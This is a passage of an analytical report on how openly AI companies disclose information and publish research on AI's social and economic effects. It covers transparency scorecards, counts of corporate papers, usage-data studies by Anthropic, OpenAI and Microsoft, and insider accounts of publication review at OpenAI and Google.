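The 55 per cent score for research on societal risks is based on four points that the researchers took from the commitment's explanatory text, which covers trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and protecting children. None of the four requires a published study of AI's effects on society, so the score does not show whether companies published any.

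The scoring had odd results. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no point for its research on fairness in AI because they did not consider it safety research. OpenAI earned the safety research point for its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, and the privacy point for an explanation for consumers of how it tries to limit the use of personal information. Neither document is research on societal risks in the ordinary sense, though both may be useful. The researchers found the four points exceptionally hard to judge and questioned whether commitments this broad mean anything.

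The scoring gives no credit for consulting the public. The closest criterion awards a point for helping citizens understand AI, and no company earned it. Anthropic got no credit for inviting about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for a model, because the exercise did not teach them about the technology. This is a fair reading, since the commitments do not cover consultation, but it means a company could abandon every form of public dialogue without losing a point.

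### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build these models on 100 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria cover the resources used to build the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution, use and effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition and compares it with the earlier ones. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Index and the White House scorecard, so the two are not fully independent.

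The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The highest score rose from 54 to 85 and then to IBM's 95 in 2025. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney had the lowest score in 2025, at 14 each. The 2025 edition, published that December, was still the latest in early December 2026.

The test changed in 2025, so these averages alone don't show that companies have gone back to the secrecy of 2023. Only nine of the 100 points stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers derived the remaining 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list those it specifically trained the model to have.

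The list of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entering the Index for the first time. These four averaged 21.5, while the other nine companies averaged 49. Those nine had averaged only about six points more in 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in the list of companies. The remaining six points reflect both stricter criteria and real reductions in openness, and nobody can separate the two precisely.

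A third change is in who wrote the reports. In 2024 every company in the Index wrote its own, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile them for six of the 13, including Anthropic and Mistral. Those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own. Companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway, but they also lose the chance to disclose information that outsiders could not find.

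Some of the decline is nevertheless real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the energy it used to train its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

### What happened when companies were asked

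The rise in 2024 is more informative about what makes companies disclose information. For the 2023 edition, the researchers gathered what companies had already published. A few months later, they asked companies to fill in a report covering all 100 points, and 14 of the 19 they contacted did so. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 points each. For three smaller developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), the new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

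This is better evidence of cause and effect than a compliance score. The information was not public until the researchers asked for it and the companies released it in documents written for that purpose. Some companies might have published parts of it anyway with their next model, but it seems unlikely that all 14 were about to do so within the same few months.

Some of the new information was minor. Several companies revealed that they had not employed people to create training data, which earned them points on labour practices even though they had none to describe. Others disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used, or explained how they enforce their rules for users. Some also set up internal procedures for answering the researchers' questions. The request therefore changed what companies disclosed and, to some extent, their procedures, but there is no sign that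 it changed their models.

It was not the result of a promise either, since companies could refuse to answer without breaking any commitment. The researchers asked specific questions and ranked the companies publicly. This suggests that a vague promise to be open could achieve more if somebody regularly asked each signatory the same detailed questions, but the Index alone cannot show whether having made a promise makes a company more likely to answer.

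The security of model weights suggests how the two scorecards might work together. Most of the White House signatories had published nothing on it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement to new disclosures that the Index prompted. The scorecards cover different companies and use different criteria, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, at least some companies probably scored zero earlier because nobody had asked them for the information in the right way.

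The gains lasted for some companies but not others. The six companies that have appeared in every edition scored an average of seven points higher in 2025 than in 2023, despite the stricter criteria. AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Meta and OpenAI went from being the most open of the six in 2023 to the least open in 2025.

Companies have become less willing to answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 14 of the 19 companies contacted for the 2024 edition submitted reports (74 per cent), but only seven of the 23 contacted for the next one did (30 per cent). The longer list explains little of this drop, since the number of reports also halved. Being ranked may influence companies most while they hope to improve their position, and less once the ranking is familiar and a low score has proved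 harmless.

### Usage and impact

Companies disclose very little on the questions closest to the Partnership on AI's old promise of open research. In 2025 they earned 25 per cent of the available points on usage data and 29 per cent on impact. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

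Writer scored 100 per cent on usage and IBM 80, and without them the average falls to 13 per cent. Those two scores may overstate how much the companies disclosed. Under the 2025 rules, a company can generally earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming whoever holds it. IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, and they explained that they lack information on how their customers use the models. An honest explanation is useful, but the public still doesn't learn how the models are used.

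Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 60 per cent on usage data, helped by its reports on what people do with Claude. Amazon and OpenAI scored 20 per cent, and Google and Meta scored zero.

The Index also measures less than the word "impact" implies. Its seven points cover the main products built on a model, the number of users, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business customers, the largest government contracts, and any assessment of the model's benefits. These facts would help researchers study social effects, but none of the points is specifically for reporting lost jobs, discrimination or other harm. A company could therefore score full marks on impact without publishing anything about these harms. Earlier editions included more direct questions about effects, such as which market sectors a model affected, but the researchers replaced most of them with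 questions about users and applications.

### How companies reply

Wang and colleagues do not mention giving companies a chance to contest their scores, but several companies had already published accounts of how they were meeting the White House commitments. Meta considered that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited this material under public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared something it had not published. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, but had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

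*MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress a year after they signed, and six answered. Wang and colleagues report that the results showed evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for reporting flaws. They consider their own findings largely similar, but their averages for red-teaming and public reporting fit less well. Red-teaming averaged only 35 per cent across all 16 signatories, while public reporting averaged 64 per cent, the second-highest score of the eight commitments.

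In the Index's formal reply stage in 2025, each company received its provisional scores and had a week to respond. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 items, and their scores typically rose by almost ten points out of 100. Many also met with the researchers. A company's final score therefore depends partly on how much staff time it is willing to spend on the exercise.

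Companies gave various reasons for what they still withheld. Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 points. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 points, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, sometimes with a more specific explanation. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison it, that details of computing power could reveal trade secrets, and that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. It also said that some of its models' downstream impacts were difficult to measure.

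Some of this is plausible, especially the worry about competitors. IBM scored 95, so a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM may have less to lose. It put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and it advertises trustworthiness to corporate customers. A developer that has spent far more on a leading model has more to protect. The worry about competitors is weaker for usage data, because a breakdown of what people use a chatbot for would not help a rival build one.

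One company that declined to take part said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this sort of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

### Why compliance is not the same as an effect

Both scorecards give companies no credit for what they don't disclose. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, which may well have been thorough, but it earned no point because it had not shown that they covered the required risks.

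The opposite error is at least as important for a reader who wants to know whether promises work. A company can earn a point for what it publishes even when its other conduct conflicts with it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two organisations that combat child sexual abuse, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. Wang and colleagues mention this contradiction, but they chose to reward constructive steps consistently instead of weighing each company's whole record.

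Yes-or-no scoring also hides delays. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 well after it should have, and Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments as a result. A late report is much less useful to anyone deciding whether to use a new model, but on a year-end scorecard it earns the same point as one published on the day of release.

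Even an accurate compliance score would not show that the promise had made a difference. The White House scorecard has no measurement from before the promise. The researchers' search script covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce its point for protecting children based on a document from 2019, four years before Salesforce made the promise, so the promise cannot have been the reason for what the company was doing.

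The White House scorecard also has no comparison group, because all 16 companies signed. The Index provides a rough one. Six of the 13 companies in its 2025 edition had signed the White House commitments, and they averaged 48, against 35 for the seven that had not. But the groups are so small that IBM alone accounts for most of the gap, and without it the signatories average 38. Writer and AI21 Labs never signed, and they scored higher than every signatory except IBM.

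Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the 2025 Index, companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. But the code came out while the researchers were already scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe that it had not affected how much companies disclosed. If they are right, the code caused none of this gap, and companies that were already more open were more likely to sign.

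A better test may be possible for the promise that developers made in New Delhi in February 2026 to publish usage data by the Geneva summit in 2027. Shortly before the promise, the Index recorded how much usage information five of the six reported signatories disclosed. The sixth, Microsoft, had declined to take part. The Index also covers companies outside that group, including Alibaba and xAI, which scored zero on usage data, as did the signatories Google and Meta. If a later edition uses the same questions, and Google and Meta improve while Alibaba and xAI do not, there will be stronger evidence that this promise changed disclosure than there is now for any of the White House commitments.

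## What company researchers publish on social and economic effects

A company could earn every point for societal research on the White House scorecard without publishing any studies of AI's effects on society. Counting papers is a more direct check, and two research teams that did so both found that companies publish little about the social effects of AI products in use. Some developers have started to publish figures on what people ask their chatbots to do. These figures cover work much better than the papers do, but they do not show who lost a job.

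### How many firms study responsible AI

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, measured how much firms publish on AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. They call this work responsible AI research and the rest of the field conventional AI research. They used five datasets that together contain more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations.

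In a study of 519 firms, only 34.5 per cent had published any responsible AI research. The leading AI firms published much less of it than conventional research, and less of it than the leading universities did. The firms' papers also covered a narrower range of topics.

The 34.5 per cent figure counts a firm with one such paper the same as a firm with a hundred, so it measures the share of firms that publish this work but not how much they publish. It also covers only peer-reviewed articles, so it leaves out social research that a company puts in a system card or on its own website, as Anthropic does with its Economic Index.

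### What patents can show

Ahmed and colleagues looked at patents to see whether this research reaches products. A patent lists earlier work related to the invention, which can include academic papers. If a patent for a recruitment tool cites a paper on detecting bias in CVs, the inventors or the patent examiner thought the paper was relevant.

Patents cited 88 responsible AI papers from industry and 7,532 conventional ones. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that commercial AI rarely builds on responsible AI research. The ratio is about 86 to one, but firms also publish far more conventional papers. If they had published 1,000 responsible AI papers and 86,000 conventional ones (invented numbers), patents would have cited roughly 9 per cent of each. The counts therefore show that little of industry's responsible AI research appears in patents, but not that inventors ignore it more than other research.

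Even a patent citation rate would miss a lot about how research affects development, because firms keep some techniques secret and patent some inventions they never sell. Research on social effects also tends to lead to decisions that nobody would patent, like dropping a feature, hiring different people to label data, or perhaps cancelling a product. A citation is therefore reasonable evidence that research reached the people describing an invention, but a missing citation is weak evidence that the research had no influence.

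In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia traced responsible AI papers into patents and repositories where programmers share code. Papers took about a year to reach code and up to eight years to reach patents. Much responsible AI research is less than eight years old, so the patent count could rise even if companies don't change how they behave.

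### Research before and after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published between January 2020 and March 2025 with the output of six American universities. Partway through this period, in July 2023, all five companies (Google DeepMind through its parent) promised the White House that they would prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

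The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, for a total of 9,439 papers. They kept those that mentioned a word like "safety", "bias" or "risk", then used an OpenAI model to judge whether each one dealt with safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used the model to assign each of these to one of eight categories, based only on the title and abstract.

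Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, the full collection contains 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

About one in six of the company papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with one in eight of the university papers. Ahmed and colleagues' apparently opposite finding rests on a different definition. Strauss and colleagues include alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing what models can do, both of which companies need to make a product that works. Ahmed and colleagues looked for critical study of AI's place in society, which companies can more easily do without.

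Most of the companies' safety research was on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate attention to bias had waned, and they describe it as a subject that only academics now pursue. This is awkward for companies that had promised less than two years earlier to prioritise research on it. They may have studied bias privately, which the White House wording allows, but there is no sign that the promise led to more published work.

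The researchers also searched all the papers, whatever their category, for words connected with risky uses and known problems:

| Subject of the search | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 | 16 |
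| Advertising, marketing and recruitment | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Strauss and colleagues counted a total of 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 per cent of the universities' output). The columns add up to slightly more, presumably because some papers matched two searches. No paper from either group dealt with chatbot addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

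Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but more than six for every company paper on misinformation. The two groups published almost the same number on errors, so companies gave that subject about twice as large a share of their output as universities did. One possible reason is that inventing facts makes a chatbot a worse product, while helping a customer write propaganda may not. Similarly, AI ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they made most progress when they could present a concern as a matter of product quality.

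Strauss and colleagues' sorting was rough in places. They put several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, under alignment, although their own definitions place it among the risks that follow release. They treat testing as mostly work done before release, but when they had two AI models examine the testing papers, 15 to 35 per cent dealt substantively with real use. They also left out system cards, where OpenAI, for one, has discussed effects on industries and occupations. None of their searches included words such as "wages" or "unemployment", so the count is very weak evidence about research on jobs.

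Strauss and colleagues explain the pattern partly by financial incentives, since companies can best see the harm their products do but also have the most to lose by describing it. They also blame a school of thought that sees the danger in the model itself and its possible future abilities, which makes problems with today's products seem less urgent. Neither explanation accounts for the universities, where only 6 per cent of papers dealt with the same subjects. Academics lack the data because companies hold the records of how people use their systems. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies typically restrict what academic partners can see and require approval before publication. The universities are therefore a low standard to compare companies with.

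The researchers want companies to give accredited outsiders access to usage records, with legal protection for both sides. Their study also contains some evidence that companies are becoming less open, as their published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so corporate secrecy can't explain the whole decline.

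### How Anthropic sorts conversations into job tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index covers some of what these counts miss. Anthropic has Claude read private conversations so that it can draw useful information from them without exposing anyone. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic described asking Claude to judge from anonymised transcripts how complex each task was, how much skill it took, whether it was for work, study or personal use, how much freedom Claude had, and whether it succeeded.

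Claude matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. Anthropic publishes totals for groups of conversations, and leaves out or merges small groups to protect people's privacy.

Suppose a lawyer pastes in a German supply contract and asks for it in English. The system would handle the conversation roughly like this:

1. Claude matches the request to the task of translating documents.
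2. Translators normally do that task, so the conversation counts towards translators and their typical wage, although the user is a lawyer.
3. Claude labels the output as a translation and the purpose as work.
4. The lawyer handed over the whole task, so the conversation counts as "automation". It would still count if she went on to ask for a more formal tone. If she had worked through the meaning of a difficult clause with Claude, it would probably count as "augmentation", Anthropic's term for more collaborative use.
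5. The conversation adds one to several totals, and the published data include neither the contract nor the lawyer's name.

The second step is a weakness for readers who want to know whose work is changing. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared its usage records with a survey of users. Managers made up 23 per cent of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 per cent of sessions. Managers were apparently using Claude for other tasks, such as writing or analysis, and the Index assigned those conversations to other occupations.

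### The June 2026 figures

The June edition, the most recent, covers ordinary chats, Claude Code (a programming tool), Cowork (a tool for longer office tasks) and business software that connects directly to Claude.

In chat and Cowork, 93 per cent of conversations produced an output that Claude could classify. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to nearly half at weekends.

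The delegation figures are more relevant to jobs. When people produced a blog post or article, the typical conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session contained one human instruction. Across all outputs, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks. If an employer switches to Claude Code, its staff may therefore do less of the work even though their tasks stay the same.

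Anthropic also found that people stayed more involved in better-paid work. Users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations as in those matched to the worst-paid third. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like helping workers than displacing them. That is plausible for the person in the conversation, but an employer might need fewer lawyers if each one could do the work of two by working closely with Claude.

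Outsiders can reuse much of this. Anthropic runs a public website, last updated on 26 June 2026, where anyone can explore the data by US state and for hundreds of occupations. The June edition also separates the monthly figures for chat and Cowork from those for business software. Outside economists can recalculate Anthropic's percentages, but they can't read the conversations to check the labels behind them, such as whether Claude mislabeled coursework as paid work.

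Comparisons over time also need care because the method has changed. Until June, each edition used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples continuously and has added a new classifier. Percentages can also mislead when total use is growing. If translation falls from 5 to 4 per cent of conversations while the total number of conversations doubles, the number of translation conversations rises by 60 per cent. The Transparency Index found that developers don't publish the detailed totals needed to check for this.

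### OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies

In September 2025, OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues. Automated classifiers sorted a large sample of messages from consumer accounts, so the researchers did not have to read them. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Writing made up about 40 per cent of work-related messages, and programming made up only about 4 per cent of all messages.

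By contrast, computing and mathematical occupations account for about 30 per cent of Claude's use. The two companies define their categories differently, but that can't fully explain so large a gap. Programmers make up a much larger share of Claude's users. A single company's figures therefore give a badly distorted picture of how people use AI.

OpenAI's researchers also tested their classifiers against human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. This gives outsiders some idea of how often the labels are wrong. They cannot tell from this test whether the classifiers do equally well on OpenAI's private data, or whether the company would have published a result less favourable to itself. Resignations from its economics team have made the second question harder to dismiss.

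Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had published *Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI* two months earlier. They analysed 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot, and separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. When someone asks how to get a printer working, the user is operating office equipment, but Copilot is doing the job of a trainer. In 40 per cent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. Which set a company counts therefore makes a large difference. The printer conversation is help for an office worker if it is classified by the user's goal, but competition for the person who used to answer such questions if it is classified by what the AI did.

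### Delivery on the New Delhi promise

The New Delhi pledge of February 2026 called for statistical insights based on usage data, not the data themselves (Kumar, 2026). It also covered Indian developers. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, whose users may be quite different from the American companies' users.

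By December 2026 Anthropic had clearly published material of the promised kind. After the summit it published a fifth edition on usage in February, which Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists, and then the June edition. It is also the signatory whose data outsiders can most obviously explore. But Anthropic was already publishing such reports before the summit, so its record is poor evidence that the promise changed anything.

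OpenAI's and Microsoft's 2025 studies predate the promise, so they can't count as fulfilling it. But they make it harder for either company to claim that such work is impractical or incompatible with privacy. No signatory is late yet, because the deadline is in 2027. Google and Meta, which scored zero on usage data in the Transparency Index, will provide better evidence of whether the promise changes what companies publish.

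According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the pledge aims to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", so what the records leave out matters a good deal.

### What usage data leave out

Usage data are weakest on lost jobs, because an AI developer can't see whether a user's employer later advertises fewer of them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A young applicant who never gets an interview may have no Claude account, and so would be missing from the usage data even if the company that rejected her used Claude every day.

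Anthropic has found the same pattern in its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring while AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did more and more of the work. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The timing suggests a link, but Anthropic's needs could have changed for other reasons as it grew, and few employers use AI as heavily.

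These studies count in Anthropic's favour as open research, because finding fewer openings for young people is not good publicity. The company has also published *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the American economy in 2030. In its fastest-growth scenarios, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. But news that AI can do the work of junior staff also gives employers a reason to buy it. Evidence that Claude harmed its users, or saved customers less money than they expected, would test the company's openness more.

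Surveys can capture some of what the logs miss. For its June edition, Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their use of Claude. Ten per cent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year. More than a third thought there was a greater than 60 per cent chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. Respondents also thought AI could do more of their work than the usage records for their occupations implied, so the records may understate how far AI has reached into some jobs.

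Anthropic's survey reached only Claude users and excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied. Women made up 12 per cent of the sample. Computing and mathematical workers made up about 30 per cent, against 4 per cent of US employment, and drivers, cooks and builders were under-represented. One of the more reassuring findings was that the people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but could not rule out that enthusiasts delegate more. The people who benefit from delegating may also be different from those who lose work because of it. The survey could include an optimistic manager who no longer needs an assistant, but miss the assistant, who didn't use Claude.

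Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions for a study it released in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of the sessions, but surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A use that takes up a small share of sessions could therefore change a profession more than the most common use does.

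The last large gap in coverage is other companies' customers. In 2025 Strauss and colleagues criticised Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool for covering only people who used Anthropic's app. The company has since partly answered this by extending its analysis to business software that sends traffic directly to Anthropic. The analysis still excludes customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service, and Anthropic can't report on people who use ChatGPT or Gemini.

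### From published findings to product decisions

Anthropic presents the Index as a source of data for workers, employers and policymakers, not as a way of deciding what to build. On its *Economics* research page, the company says these groups need reliable data for the decisions they face, and does not mention its own product teams. The June edition's closing discussion is about better measurement and informing the public, and does not connect any of the findings to a change in Claude or a delayed release.

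Some of the findings could plausibly lead to a change in Claude. Its answers typically required about a year more education to understand than the questions did, and the gap was 2.6 years when people asked for images and graphics. Anthropic suggests this may be because people type short, informal prompts and get polished prose back. A product team might still decide that Claude should write more simply. If the company cited the study when it made that change, that would be good evidence that the research affected the system.

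Without such a statement, even a change made soon after publication would prove little. As Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, AI companies already revise their models in response to testing and user feedback. A company can also learn from its usage records without publishing them, so a product team could read the same figures months before the public and act on them even if no report appeared. Publication mainly informs people who could not see the records before. For example, an employer might read about the fall in junior hiring and decide to keep its trainee programme, without any change to Claude.

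## Accounts from insiders and partners of who decides what is published

Publication counts don't show which papers a company blocked. People who wrote or reviewed those papers, or heard about them at work, do know. Since 2020 several have spoken publicly, mostly about OpenAI and Google. They can explain who is able to block a study and on what grounds, which no scorecard covers. But many spoke after leaving in a disagreement, and the companies rarely respond in enough detail for a reader to judge who is right.

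### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do. Futurism's *Closed Book* traces the claim to four anonymous WIRED sources, who said at least two members of the economic research team had left out of frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

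Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. If an OpenAI economist found that ChatGPT was reducing demand for junior copywriters, taking responsibility could mean publishing the finding and paying for retraining, or it could mean holding the paper back until the company had something reassuring to announce with it.

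OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had widened the scope of its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Cunningham could still be right even if this is true, because a growing team can publish more papers while avoiding awkward subjects. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names a study that OpenAI blocked. Both outlets rely on WIRED, as does Futurism, so the three articles amount to one piece of evidence.

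The reporting line is a more concrete reason for concern. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert on damage control. Even if Lehane never interfered with a paper, an economist with an unwelcome finding would know that the department's head answered to the executive in charge of OpenAI's political relations, and might choose a different topic without being asked.

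OpenAI's later publications don't settle the matter. In April 2026 its economists released a study of which jobs AI threatens, so the subject was not off limits. Morningstar reported that they put 18 per cent of US jobs at "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, but thought reorganisation or expansion was more likely than losses even for those jobs. That conclusion was reassuring, but 18 per cent of US jobs is more than 25 million, and a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably not have published that estimate.

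In June 2026 OpenAI announced an Economic Research Exchange, in which selected academics work with its economists and get access to its data, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). OpenAI also brings in professors part-time as "economists in residence". These schemes could address Cunningham's complaint if participants can publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval. If OpenAI picks the projects and approves the papers, outside economists would face the same constraint as its employees.

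Pamela Mishkin, who led the economic research team for a time, left in May 2026. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), a Washington Post article, reports that she had pushed OpenAI to share internal data on how people use ChatGPT. Her main point was that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT would give policymakers only partial information, which she had to explain to them at the New Delhi summit in February, where companies pledged to publish usage data.

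The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that academics who had joined technology companies had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the industry, but he declined to name the companies, and his account cannot be checked without knowing which papers and companies he meant. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, said most of the people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future in which they worked for Anthropic. He thought such hopes could narrow what academics study and recommend, even before a company hires them.

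The companies say they do publish bad news. Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's internal think tank, said in May 2026 that its research produces better data for the world even when the findings are negative. Anthropic has published a study of its own falling share of junior hires, for example, so it does release some unwelcome findings, but outsiders can't tell what proportion.

### Publication review at OpenAI and Google

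Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, a year before the WIRED report. He had been head of policy research and led a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. On leaving, he wrote that OpenAI was so high-profile, "and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers to the new chief economist, so the group Cunningham later left had come partly from Brundage's team.

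Brundage's account is more measured than Cunningham's. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publication, and had helped write OpenAI's. He also left for other reasons, including wanting independence and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. The mechanism he described can block papers even if nobody is trying to hide anything. If a paper needs approval from four departments, and each independently approves 80 per cent of what it sees, only about 41 per cent of papers get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

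In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Helen Toner, then a member of the company's board, about an academic paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

The best-known case of this kind is Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from the internet. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

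Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, said the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before it was due, although the process required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both would be ordinary reasons to delay a paper. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his own submissions only for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google applied a stricter standard to a paper that criticised a technology it was building into its products.

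Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced a further review for "sensitive topics", and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This is stronger evidence than the Gebru dispute alone, because one researcher's missed deadline or relations with her managers cannot explain a general rule. Google introduced the review despite being a founding member of the Partnership on AI, whose tenet on open research has no exception for sensitive topics.

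Gebru's paper came out in March 2021 anyway, because some of its authors did not work for Google, and the dispute made it one of the most widely read papers in AI ethics. A company could much more easily stop a study that relies on its private records, because without those records the outside authors would have nothing to publish.

In April 2025 the Financial Times described tighter publication rules at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Some said the company was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its updated policies preserved its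 teams' ability to publish.

According to an employee, Google DeepMind blocked a paper describing weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like a hostile act, but a person close to the company said it doesn't block papers on security flaws. If the employee was right, rivalry can lead a company to suppress criticism of a competitor as well as of itself. The timing also fits the fall in Google DeepMind's output that Strauss and colleagues measured between 2023 and 2024, although several universities' output fell too.

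### When ethics staff can change a product

Public disputes are unusual, so interviews with people who had none are a useful check. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most described responsible AI work as reactive, starting when a journalist, customer or regulator raised a problem. They often found that nobody was accountable for the outcome and the company rewarded staff for other things.

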